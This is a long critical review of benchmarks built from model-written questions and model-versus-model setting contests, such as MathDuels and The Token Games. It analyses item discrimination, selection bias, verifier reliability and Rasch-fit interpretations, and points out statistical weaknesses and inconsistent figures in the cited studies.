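Discrimination here is the corrected item-total correlation, which is the correlation between models' results on one item and their scores on the rest. With ten models, the value for a single item is mostly noise, but an average over hundreds of items is steadier. All six averages are positive, so models that solve one of these items tend to solve the others. That doesn't establish that the items measure computer science or medicine, because the remaining items are model-written too. Scores on the four original tests would have been an obvious reference for comparison.

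Most of the items were easy for the panel. If ten models each had an independent 83% chance of solving each item, all ten would solve about 16% of the items, and those items couldn't separate the models. Real models often solve the same items, so the true fraction is probably higher.

The averages may also leave out much of the data. The counts of kept items listed beside them add up to 5,137 rather than 14,893, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

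### Rejected items and discrimination

The study's main claim is that setters with more rejected items also write items that separate other models less well (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many tests look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous.

Anyone can recompute the figure from the table, but it uses only six points. With six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated columns would give a correlation of 0.62 or more, in either direction, about 19% of the time.

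Most of the correlation comes from GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected items and the highest discrimination. Without it, the correlation across the other five setters is −0.15. In English computer science, which has eight setters, the correlation is +0.04. In Chinese computer science it is −0.56, but it becomes +0.10 without Llama 4 Maverick, which had 23.9% of its items rejected. The ranking of the setters also varies. Qwen3-Next is last in the table above but first in Chinese computer science, with a mean of 0.434, while Llama drops from second place to last.

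The claim is still plausible, since a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question weakens the link between an item and ability. But the averages cover only the items that survived the filter. Even a solid correlation could mean either that the filter missed more flaws from careless setters or that those setters' sound items were also less useful.

The panel gave 18,305 graded answers to items outside the final set, so a direct test was possible. It would have compared how well each setter's rejected and kept items separated models, using hundreds of items instead of six averages.

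### What happened to the adversarial items

The item counts are better evidence that writing hard questions produces flawed ones. They show how many items of each kind the setters wrote and how many the filter kept.

| Kind of item | Written | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12,620 | 11,597 | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 4,038 | 3,289 | 18.5% |
| Lowest level of difficulty | 2,272 | 2,174 | 4.3% |
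| Highest level of difficulty | 1,554 | 1,244 | 19.9% |
| Multiple choice, one right answer | 10,324 | 9,708 | 6.0% |
| Structured answer, such as a list or table | 1,439 | 1,094 | 24.0% |

The filter rejected adversarial items 2.3 times as often as standard ones. With more than 4,000 adversarial items, the difference can't be chance, but it may not all be due to the adversarial request. Setters may have written more adversarial items at the higher levels or in the riskier formats, and the counts don't separate these effects.

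After filtering, the adversarial items probably also contain more flaws than the standard ones. If the filter catches 80% of flawed items and removes nothing else, 5.7% of the remaining adversarial items would still be flawed, compared with 2.2% of the standard ones.

Zheng and colleagues don't report discrimination separately for adversarial items, though it would be the most useful number for judging them. The averages in the first table combine adversarial and standard items, and 78% of the kept items are standard. We therefore can't tell from this study whether adversarial items written by models separate other models better or worse than standard ones do.

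The study reports how far the accuracy of strong models falls between a setter's standard items and its adversarial ones. The drop varied widely, reaching 62.1 points on the Chinese theory-of-mind items that Qwen3-Next wrote, which Zheng and colleagues give as an example of effective adversarial design. They may be right, but wrong answer keys that got past the filter would also lower the accuracy of strong models. Overall, Qwen3-Next had the largest shares of rejected items and of items with negative discrimination. Someone should check the answer keys before treating this drop as evidence of effective design.

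### Whether the filter removed the right items

The model that judged quality saw the question, the answer key and a sample of the panel's answers. The panel's answers make wrong keys easier to spot, but a sound item with a tempting wrong answer can look just like an item with a wrong key. The filter could therefore remove the items most useful to an adversarial test, and some of the 18.5% may be sound.

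The opposite mistake is also possible. When the panel makes the same error as the setter, the sample answers match the wrong key, and the judge may be less likely to reject it. One way to measure both effects would be to rerun the judge without the sample answers and see which decisions change.

Unusually, the prompts also told the models on the panel to give only the final answer, with no reasoning or steps. A model that has to name a letter at once may fail a multi-step problem that it would solve if it could write out the steps. Some models can reason internally before they write anything and others can't, so part of the separation between models may reflect this difference rather than knowledge of the subject.

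Two human raters checked 25 items from each of the six setters, and both gave complete ratings for 146 of the 150 items. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of those 146, or 3.4%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, but of the five that at least one rater considered fatally flawed, they agreed on only one. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was just 0.32. It was 0.02 for whether the key was correct, which the raters scored from 1 to 5, and −0.88 for ambiguity, far worse than chance. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two raters used the scale and to most items getting high marks. Whatever the cause, the audit can't confirm that the filter removed the right items.

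### Rankings, and whether good solvers are good setters

A test can have weak items and still rank models correctly, so the study also used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking from each setter's items with a reference ranking. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models. Agreement varied sharply between the nine versions. In some, every setter's items produced similar rankings, and in others the ranking depended on which setter wrote the test. The study shows these results in a chart but gives no values in the text.

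The choice of reference ranking matters as much as the value of τ. Some reference rankings came from the original human-written tests, and others from pooled results on the generated items. Agreement with the pooled results shows that setters are consistent with one another, but they would also be consistent if they all shared a quirk. The researchers used the same answers to compare how models did on items from their own family and on items from other families, and the differences were modest on average.

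Finally, Zheng and colleagues asked whether models that answer well also write good tests. They combined discrimination, rejected items and negative discrimination into one quality score for each setter. This score had a rank correlation of 0.37 with answering skill, which they took as evidence that writing tests is a separate ability. But with six models and no ties, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant, so 0.37 is compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

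### Searching for topics that separate models

Setters in this study had to guess which items would be hard. Other systems test items on models first and keep those that score best on a formula. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for whole topics.

GPT-4 Turbo proposes a topic, reads Wikipedia articles about it and writes 50 questions with answers. A test model then answers them without the articles, and GPT-4 Turbo uses its accuracy to choose harder topics in the next round. After eight rounds, 17 models answer the questions, and the system picks the topic with the highest score:

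score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is one minus the accuracy of the best model. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from earlier tests. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a few hundred new questions on the winning topic.

Suppose five models score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Difficulty is 0.3 and separability is 0.12, which adds 1.2 to the total. If the weakest model had scored 70% and the strongest 30%, neither number would change, and novelty would probably be higher. The formula does the reverse of a check with anchor items, because it penalises a topic on which models rank as they usually do. That is reasonable when the aim is to find unexpected gaps in a model's knowledge, as it was here. But a topic would also get a high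 score if a quirk of the setter upset the ranking.

To check whether the unusual results depended on who wrote the questions, Li and colleagues had people write roughly 50 questions on each of the winning topics. They concluded that the results did not depend on this, but Gemini Pro's rank among the 17 models, one of their main examples, only partly supports that conclusion.

| Topic | Gemini Pro's usual rank | Rank on GPT-4 Turbo's questions | Rank on people's questions |
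|---|---|---|---|
| Secret societies (history) | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Fordism (economics) | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Permian extinction (science) | 7 | 14 | 5 |

Gemini Pro does seem to have had little knowledge of Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. On the other two topics, most or all of the drop disappeared when people wrote the questions. Chance may explain part of this, since a score near 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven points. Still, a weakness that appears with only one question writer is poor evidence of a gap in knowledge.

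The human-written questions were easier than GPT-4 Turbo's on all three topics, but they separated the models better in economics (separability of 0.042 against 0.026) and science (0.057 against 0.031). GPT-4 Turbo's questions did slightly better in history. Harder questions are not necessarily more informative, and some of the extra difficulty here seems not to have helped separate the models.

Li and colleagues report that their questions separated models better than the matching subjects in MMLU, an older test, did in history, economics and science. But applying their formula to the accuracies they list for all 17 models gives the opposite result.

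| Subject | Separability of the generated questions | Separability of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Economics | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Science | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The published separability figures may cover only some of the models. On the full panel, the harder questions pushed most models closer together.

Much of the difficulty came from the Wikipedia articles. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without them, the best models got everything right. With the articles, it could ask for details, such as how far a carbon isotope ratio in buried sediment lies below normal. Workers and PhD students judged about 5% of the answers to be wrong, so the articles also helped keep most answers correct. But a question that is hard because its answer is an obscure detail in one article mainly tests recall.

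### Keeping the items that models fail

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to single items. GPT-4o describes the skill an existing item tests and writes five new versions of the item. After the answer keys are checked, three models drawn from a pool of six answer the versions. The system keeps the versions with the highest average loss, a measure of how badly the models did, and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round. After three rounds, it replaces the original item with the version the models answered worst.

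This made the tests much harder. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74% to 26%. The paper's summary says that the models also became easier to tell apart, but in its own results for the default setting, separability fell from 15.2 to 12.2 percentage points on GSM8K, from 17.1 to 14.5 on a set of harmful requests, and from 8.5 to 7.2 on CommonsenseQA.

That follows from the method, because the selection rule rewards only failure. An item that all three models fail beats one that two fail and the best one solves. Liu and colleagues also want a test to have both high separability and high "fairness", meaning that failures are spread evenly over the models. With their definitions, fairness is 100 minus separability, so a test can't improve on one without getting worse on the other.

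Rewarding items that models fail also favours flawed items, as in any adversarial filter. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o rewrote a question but left out a necessary time limit, so the new version had no answer. Three annotators checked 100 of the new maths items and judged 96 correct. The best model fails 41% of the test, so if it fails all the flawed items, they make up about a tenth of its errors. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searches for the failures of a single target model, uses only questions with verifiable answers to guard against flawed items.

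### Keeping the items that split a panel

A more direct approach is to reward disagreement. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates tests of safety, privacy, false statements and excessive refusal. As in other safety tests, a refusal can count as correct. Models write candidate items from outside material such as Wikipedia or a database of AI incidents. For the privacy tests, software fills in templates instead.

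A panel of models then answers all the candidate items, and the system chooses a set that scores well on four measures. Two measure how much the items differ in wording from one another and from those in the existing test. The other two are calculated from the panel's answers. Difficulty is the share of models that fail an item, and separability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share that pass. Separability has the highest weight of the four, 5, and peaks at 0.25, when half the panel passes.

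The resemblance to item information, *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), is misleading because separability omits the discrimination *a* and uses a *p* averaged over models of all levels. The three items from the earlier example, each solved by three out of ten models, all have a separability of 0.21, although their correlations with the rest score were 0.80, −0.04 and −0.80. An item with a wrong key can therefore have as high a separability as an excellent one. The system relies on checks of each item's label to keep such items out.

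Those checks seem fairly good for the safety items. Two people reviewed 200 of them, and both agreed with the assigned label on 93.5%.

### Why selected items do worse on new models

Any method that picks items by their results on a panel of models picks some of them by luck. Suppose ten models each have an 80% chance of solving every item in a pool of 1,000, so the items don't separate the models at all. On about 26 of the items, exactly five models will succeed by chance, which gives those items the maximum separability of 0.25. A test made from them looks hard because the panel averages 50% on it, but ten new models with the same 80% chance would average about 80%.

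Real pools contain some items that separate strong models from weak ones, so selection keeps a mixture of these and items that look good by chance. To estimate the mixture, suppose the true item-total correlations in a pool have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the builder keeps the tenth of items with the highest correlations on a panel of models. The noise in each measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.33 with ten independent models and 0.13 with sixty.

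| Models in the panel | Average correlation of the kept items on that panel | Expected average on new models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Testing on a small panel of models makes the selected items look more discriminating, but the estimate is less reliable. With ten models, only about a sixth of the items' apparent gain over the pool's average is real, compared with a little over half with sixty. In general, the real share is the variance of the true correlations divided by the total variance, including noise. The same inflation explains the drop that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found when they re-estimated the most discriminating safety items on other models.

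Testing the same models on new questions doesn't show how well a benchmark separates other models. Li and colleagues chose their topics using 17 models, then wrote new questions on those topics and scored the same 17. This removes the luck of individual items but doesn't show whether the topics would separate an 18th model from the others. Liu and colleagues reused both the items and the models, since all six models they scored had also been used to choose the items. The results show how the new items affect those six models and may overstate the effect on others.

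Deniz and colleagues used three small models to guide the writing and a second group to select the items, and held back a third group for the final scores. They also used the third group to compare the selected items with random sets of the same size from the same pool. For each set, they measured the share of model pairs whose scores differed by more than one percentage point.

| Items chosen by | Pairs separated, safety | Pairs separated, false statements |
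|---|---|---|
| Chance | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| Difficulty alone | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| The full formula | 94.2% | 85.9% |

Selecting items can help separate models that weren't used in the selection. Nearly all of the gain came from selecting difficult items, and rewarding disagreement between models added little or nothing. The pool probably contained many items that almost every model passed, and removing them was enough to get most of the gain.

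A one-point difference is small, since a score of 80% on the 1,768 safety items has a standard error of about one point by itself. A pair also counts as separated regardless of which model scores higher. The held-out models overlapped in family with the other group, since both included Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, though from different generations. A stricter test would hold out whole model families.

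Even when a test separates new models, researchers need to compare its ranking with the right existing measure to know what it separates them on. The safety ranking from the generated items had almost no correlation with an existing leaderboard (τ = −0.016). Deniz and colleagues traced this to the leaderboard, which averages seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. When the ranking was compared with the seven refusal tests alone, τ rose to 0.670.

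### Writing a question for a particular pair of models

A setter that understands difficulty should be able to write questions of a chosen difficulty. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving the setter two models and asking for a maths question that exactly one of them will solve. The setter first tries four questions on the pair and receives short summaries of their answers, then writes a final question.

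Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the final question three times, and its answer, not the setter's, becomes the key if all three attempts agree. This removes questions with no stable answer, which made up under 1% of the total for every setter, but it can't catch a mistake that Gemini makes all three times.

There were 20 models to write for, which form 190 pairs. Each setter wrote ten questions for each pair, or 1,900 in all.

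| Setter | Questions that exactly one model solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

The winning setter is the same model that supplied the keys, but Pratt and colleagues report that the results hold when a different model supplies them. The less successful setters mostly wrote questions that were too easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one model in the pair was small and the other large, and worst when both were strong. The weaker result for strong pairs is discouraging because it is most important for a new benchmark to separate leading models.

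The models that wrote the questions adjusted them somewhat to the pair of models they were writing for. Pratt and colleagues gave a separate small model questions written for two weak models and questions written for two strong ones. When a leading model had written the questions, the small model failed far more of those meant for the strong pair. When weaker models had written them, there was little or no difference.

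The scoring rule counts a question as a success even if only the weaker model solves it. This makes luck hard to rule out, because a model's answers vary between attempts.

| Stronger model's chance | Weaker model's chance | Exactly one is right | Only the stronger is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 81% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A question that both models solve half the time doesn't separate them, but it would still succeed in 50% of sessions, more often than the best setter did. The setters probably weren't relying on such questions, because Gemini's success clearly depended on the gap between the two models. But we can't tell from the success rate alone how much of it was real separation. Giving each question to both models ten times, and counting only the questions that the stronger model solves more often, would largely settle this.

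Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write better-matched questions. The training gave a small reward when both models solved a question and a small penalty when neither did. They suggest this helped because unclear questions tend to look too hard. The model's success rate at writing questions rose, and its average accuracy at solving problems went up by one to three points on three maths tests and fell by about one point on a fourth. These changes are small, and two of the tests have only 30 problems, so they are weak evidence of a link between writing questions and solving them, about as weak as the correlation of 0.37.

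## Contests in which models set problems for one another

In the studies described so far, a setter gained nothing when other models failed its questions. In a contest, every model both sets and solves problems, and it earns credit for setting problems that the others can't solve. The mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior held a similar contest in 1535, setting each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. A contest between models gets new problems whenever a new model joins, so it shouldn't saturate like a fixed test. But a flawed problem can make other models fail as well as a good one can, so a setter can earn credit for either.

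### How MathDuels works

MathDuels had 19 contestants but only 15 models, because four models entered twice, once with high and once with low reasoning effort. Each contestant wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics.

Xu and colleagues divide problem writing into three stages. The model first receives an area of mathematics and writes a prompt for creating a hard problem in that area. It then follows this prompt to produce a problem and its answer, which must be a single mathematical expression. Finally, it rewrites the problem one or more times to make it harder. In their instructions, the researchers mention the contest and ask for difficult problems, but they let the model choose the content and style.

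Every other contestant then attempts the problem once, and software checks whether its answer is mathematically equivalent to the key. If at least one answer doesn't match, another model, the verifier, receives the problem, the key, and all the different answers with their reasoning. It determines whether the problem has a single well-defined solution and picks the correct answer. If the problem is ill posed, it drops out. Otherwise the verifier's choice becomes the key.

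The verifier corrected some of the setters' mistakes. One problem set by Kimi K2.5 was to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Kimi K2.5 gave 199 as the answer, but the correct answer is 98, which most of the other models found.

The last step fits a Rasch model, which estimates an ability for each solver and a difficulty for each problem. Xu and colleagues convert both to a chess-style rating scale, on which a solver rated 400 points above a problem has a 91% chance of solving it. A setter's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. A model's overall rating is the average of its solver and setter ratings.

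### What the contest found

The verifier threw out 11 of the 570 problems, which left 559 problems and 10,062 answers. For 39% of these problems, every contestant except the setter answered correctly, so those problems gave no information about which solver was better.

| Contestant | Solver rating (rank) | Setter rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2,268 (1st) | 1,473 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2,214 (2nd) | 1,624 (1st) |
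| Qwen 3.5 | 1,972 (5th) | 1,123 (13th) |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1,950 (7th) | 1,020 (19th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1,264 (19th) | 1,226 (8th) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because its problems were by far the hardest, with an average success rate of 62.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that solving and setting are partly separate skills. Their published ratings support this, since the solving and setting ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.59 across all 19 contestants. Some of the separation may be noise, because each setter rating depends on only 30 problems. Some may also come from how hard a problem each model tries to write when following the instructions. Grok 4.20, for example, tended to write textbook exercises but may have been able to write harder problems.

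At least some of the hard problems are good. One, written by Gemini, was to count the groups of order 2,024 in which every element of odd order lies in the commutator subgroup. Only 8 of 19 models solved it, and its answer key, 15, is correct. The condition requires a group of order 8 to act by inversion on both the subgroup of order 11 and the subgroup of order 23, and the five groups of order 8 allow 1, 5, 2, 5 and 2 essentially different ways of doing so.

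Xu and colleagues also tested how much each writing stage contributes, using the four strongest setters. Each version of the procedure produced 432 answers.

| Writing procedure | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when solvers could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a problem directly | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Write a prompt first | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Write a prompt first, then make the problem harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

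They take the small effect of running code as evidence that the problems test reasoning rather than calculation. The small effect does make arithmetic slips an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. But code doesn't help with an ambiguous problem either, and the results don't show how many of the extra errors came from flawed problems. In Zheng and colleagues' study, requests for harder items produced more items that the filter rejected, so someone should check for flawed problems before treating the whole rise as added difficulty.

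The overall ranking is fairly stable at the top and bottom, but less so in the middle. Xu and colleagues resampled each setter's problems 10,000 times to find each contestant's plausible ranks. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be first or second and GPT-5.4 first to third, while the last four could each fall between 15th or 16th and 19th. Qwen 3.5, in the middle, could be anywhere from 6th to 12th. This resampling shows how much the ranking depends on which problems the setters happened to write, but not how it would change with a different panel of solvers.

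Xu and colleagues also argue that new models keep the contest difficult. They report that 27.6% of the problems by the two newest contestants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by the other 17. However, they count 275 problems by the newcomers and don't explain how two contestants with 30 problems each could have written more than 60. The percentage is also possible with the smaller number, since 16 problems would be 27.6% if 58 of the 60 were valid. In that case, the standard error would be about six percentage points, and the newcomers' problems would still be clearly harder than the rest.

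### What a setter's rating rewards

The Rasch fit gives a problem the difficulty *b* at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, *r*:

Σₘ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − *b*))) = *r*.

The sum runs over all the models that attempted the problem. The equation depends only on how many models were right, not on which ones. MathDuels adds a small penalty for extreme difficulties, which stops *b* from becoming infinite when no model solves a problem, but the penalty doesn't depend on which models were right either.

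A setter therefore gets the same credit for a problem whether the best half of the solvers, the worst half or a random half get it right.

A single bad problem can change a setter's rank. Under the published solver ratings, a problem that ten of 19 models fail is about 700 points harder than one that a single model fails. Replacing the easier problem with the harder one raises the average of 30 problems by about 23 points, which exceeds 8 of the 18 gaps between neighbours in the setter ranking.

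The main protection against this is the verifier, GPT-5.4 at high effort, which was also a contestant and the top-rated solver. If it made the same mistake when verifying as when solving, it would accept its own wrong answer and reject the other contestants' correct ones. This would raise its solver rating and help the setter by making the problem look harder than it was.

Xu and colleagues tested the verifier by having Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat its work on 414 problems. The two models chose the same answer on 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They disagreed on two, and the researchers worked out by hand that each model had been wrong once. Both mistakes disappeared when each verifier took a majority vote over repeated attempts.

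The two verifiers also agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence because they disagreed on about ten problems, and the original verifier excluded only 11 in the whole contest. Two verifiers that each excluded 2% or 3% of the problems at random would agree about 95% of the time. The replay therefore supports the choice of answers, but gives little evidence about whether the verifier can recognise an ill-posed problem. It also can't reveal mistakes that both models share, and Gemini was a contestant too.

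The second protection caps the credit a model gets for a problem when its own answer is wrong. If the verifier decides that the setter's answer was wrong, the problem can't count as harder than the average of the problems that setter answered correctly. A model therefore can't raise its rating above that average by writing extremely hard problems that it can't solve.

But the cap doesn't penalize wrong keys. Suppose a setter writes ten correctly keyed problems with an average difficulty of 1,600, and twenty harder ones with wrong keys. Each of the twenty counts as 1,600, so the setter's rating is 1,600, the same as if it had solved all its own problems. The cap also has no effect when the verifier accepts a wrong key. Solvers who found the right answer then appear to have failed, and the setter gets full credit.

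A two-parameter fit would use the information the Rasch fit leaves out. With only 18 solvers, it couldn't estimate a reliable discrimination for each problem, but it could estimate one for each setter. A setter's 30 problems have up to 540 answers, which should be enough to show whether abler solvers do better on them. A setter would then get credit for difficulty only if its discrimination was clearly positive. As with the clock puzzles, the solvers' abilities should come from anchor items, such as ordinary competition problems, and not from the contest itself.

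### Training a model to make questions harder

A setter in MathDuels gets no feedback on its problems. By contrast, *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rewrite existing questions and rewarded it for how difficult the new versions were.

They first had 35 models answer 2,000 hard mathematics questions and fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate each question's difficulty. They then trained a small neural network, the ranker, to predict from the wording of two questions which had the higher estimate. It was right for about 72% of pairs on the same topic, compared with 50% for guessing. They could then estimate whether a new question was harder than another without giving it to the 35 models.

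The rewriter was Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. It was first trained on 2,000 questions rewritten by GPT-5-mini. Then, during reinforcement learning, it produced several versions of each question, and each version received two rewards. One was the ranker's probability that the new version was harder than the original, minus its probability that the original was harder. The other was +1 if GPT-5-mini judged the new version correct and −1 if it didn't.

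Training made little difference to correctness. GPT-5 judged 40% of the model's questions correct before training and 42.5% after. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of 1/40, so the improvement may be a single question. Most of the raw questions were still flawed, and the final tests relied on GPT-5 to remove those that were unsolvable or had wrong answer keys, and then on a manual check of the answers.

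The rewriter produced new versions of two competition tests, AMC-23 with 40 questions and AIME-24 with 30. Li and colleagues report that 26 models lost an average of 21.73% of their scores on the new versions. They list results for only 23 models, whose average loss is 24.4%. Both averages can be correct if the other three models lost only about 1% on average.

These drops are relative, and they look smaller when counted in questions. The 23 models lost about nine percentage points on each test, or roughly three questions on AIME-24 and three or four on AMC-23. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 67% drop on AIME-24 was from three correct answers to one. GPT-5 went from 28 to 26 on the same test and still solved every question on AMC-23.

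### Harder questions or fragile models

Li and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of poor robustness, meaning that models fail when a familiar question takes an unfamiliar form. But they asked the rewriter for a "significantly more difficult version", and it often added steps or constraints. Any solver should do worse on such a test, including one that understands the mathematics but sometimes makes mistakes.

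The relative drop also makes weak models look fragile even when every model faces the same increase in difficulty, for example when all the questions on a test are equally hard and each becomes one unit harder on the Rasch scale.

| Score before | Score after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 15% |
| 50% | 27% | 46% |
| 10% | 4% | 61% |

Li and colleagues found that proprietary models were generally more robust than open ones. The proprietary models also started with higher scores, which alone would produce part of this pattern. A fairer method would be to estimate the difficulty of the new questions from one group of models, then check whether any other model's score fell further than its ability predicts.

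The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by looking at questions where the rewriter had made only surface changes, which were rewording the text, adding irrelevant information or replacing numbers. Accuracy still fell from 80% to 69% on easy questions, from 69% to 56% on medium ones and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. A drop this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹) according to McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right.

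The test shows that accuracy fell, but not why. The conclusion about robustness depends on surface changes not affecting difficulty. Different numbers can make a calculation longer, and a mistake in the new answer key would cause right answers to be marked wrong. Still, this is the best evidence of fragility in the study. A stronger test would use only wording changes that preserve the answer, and check that people find both versions equally hard.

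One of the study's examples, a rewritten training question, shows how difficult it is to change only one thing. The original asks how many times someone must pick ten marbles at a time, "with replacement", from a bag of 100 to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. The answer is 76 if each marble goes back before the next one comes out, but 72 if all ten go back together. The new version removes this ambiguity, raises the chance to 99%, and specifies which approximation and which bound to use. It is longer but may well be easier, because the solver only has to work out 100·exp(−*n*/10) ≤ 0.01, which gives 93.

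### Two questions with the same number of right answers

Li and colleagues argue that a fitted difficulty is better than a simple success rate because it takes account of which models succeeded. In their example, 13 of the 35 models solved each of two questions, but the first has a fitted difficulty of 0.599 and the second 0.778. They attribute the first question's lower difficulty to four able models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, that solved it but not the second.

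This can't be the explanation, because in a Rasch fit with complete data a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, and 13 models solved each question. At least four other models must also have solved the second question but not the first. One of the four "high-ability" models ranks only 17th of the 35 by fitted ability.

The gap probably comes from an earlier step. Li and colleagues had only 35 models, so they added 400 synthetic test takers before fitting. For half of these, they drew each answer at random, using the question's observed success rate as the chance of a right answer. The other half came from a neural network trained to imitate the response matrix. After this step, the two questions no longer had equal totals.

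If all 400 synthetic test takers had a 37% chance of answering each question correctly, random draws would typically make the two totals differ by about 14 right answers. In a table with 435 rows, that difference moves the difficulties apart by 0.13 to 0.19. The observed gap is 0.18, so the random draws could have produced all of it. The neural network may also have learned different success rates for the two questions, which could have indirectly let in some information about which models succeeded.

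The fitting method is a less likely cause. Li and colleagues used an approximation called variational inference, but the quantity it maximises also depends only on each question's total. The method would give both questions the same difficulty if it ran to the end, although stopping early could leave a small gap between them.

A two-parameter model could legitimately give the two questions different difficulties. If stronger models solved the first question, its curve would be steeper, and when the success rate is below one half, a steeper curve usually goes with a lower difficulty, *b*. Li and colleagues tried this model but chose the Rasch model, which predicted held-out answers better in their main comparison. They could settle the matter by publishing the two difficulties from a fit without the synthetic test takers.

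### Problems that a computer can check

Some contests use problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't need a model as verifier. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) includes a game called MathQuiz, in which software picks a random whole number up to 1,000 and the setter writes a question with that number as the answer. The software then hides the number and asks the setter to solve its own question. If the setter gets a different answer, it loses.

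This catches many wrong keys, but it only checks that the setter's answers are consistent. The setter that always assumes a clock change in its train puzzles would pass every time. In practice, however, fewer than 10% of games ended with the other player giving a wrong answer, so the 13 models rarely managed to write a question that was both valid and hard. When they had to build a restricted Python environment and then break out of it, they succeeded less than 2% of the time.

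In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models write short Python programs and ask one another what the programs print. The correct answer came from running the program, so it couldn't be wrong. The setter also wrote nine wrong options, and the software picked three of them for each attempt. The researchers expected setters to repeat any question that worked, so they rejected questions that were too similar to the setter's earlier ones.

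The contest ranks models only by how well they answer. Gould and colleagues also calculated an "asking skill", which is the average failure rate of the other models on a setter's questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 did better on this measure than on answering, but it couldn't answer any of its own questions more than 55% of the time. Its questions were valid because a computer had produced the answer keys, but it seems to have made them difficult by accident rather than through skill.

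When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that setters could answer themselves, most setters did better on their own questions than other models did. They interpret this as an ability to write questions that favour the setter. But the filter alone would produce some of this effect, because it removes questions that the setter fails and keeps those that its rivals fail.

More encouragingly, weak models can set questions that help rank stronger ones, at least when a computer supplies the answers. Questions from the four weaker models separated two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and the ranking barely changed when those two also set questions.

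### Hard for the wrong reason

A correct answer key doesn't guarantee that a problem measures the intended ability. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) ran 918 duels between 18 models. In each round, one model writes a Python function that returns "true" for some inputs, and the other has to find such an input. The model that writes the function must supply a working input first and loses the round if it can't.

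Opponents solved 56% of the 12,852 puzzles, and in another 28% the setter's own solution was wrong. The remaining 16% were valid and too hard for the opponent. GPT-5.4 won 60% of its rounds as setter, and GPT-5.5 came second with 38%. Models that were better at solving puzzles also tended to be better at setting them, with a rank correlation of 0.81, higher than in MathDuels.

The strongest setters often used cryptography. GPT-5.4 put hashing in 48% of its puzzles, and half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved some kind of cryptography. Henniger and Poesia gave all the puzzles to three other models, which solved 45% of the cryptography puzzles and 94% of those about the digits of numbers.

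Cryptography gives the setter an advantage that has little to do with reasoning. A hash function turns an input into a short code and is designed so that recovering the input from the code is impractical. A setter can choose a secret input, compute its code and ask for an input that produces the same code. The computer accepts the setter's solution at once, but an equally able solver may have no way to find it.

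Henniger and Poesia tested whether the puzzles were solvable by giving them back to their setters without the original notes. Either the opponent or the setter solved 95% of the valid puzzles. Henniger and Poesia regard the other 5% as genuinely difficult because most came from the strongest setters, but we would expect the same pattern if those setters relied on secrets. The 5% figure understates the problem, because these puzzles make up more than a fifth of those that won a round for the setter.

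The three extra models provide a useful check that MathDuels lacks. The setters rank in almost the same order whether they are judged by how often their puzzles defeated opponents or by how often they defeated these three models (a rank correlation of 0.99), so the puzzles were hard for models in general and not just for particular opponents. Hash puzzles would also pass this check, since they are hard for everyone.

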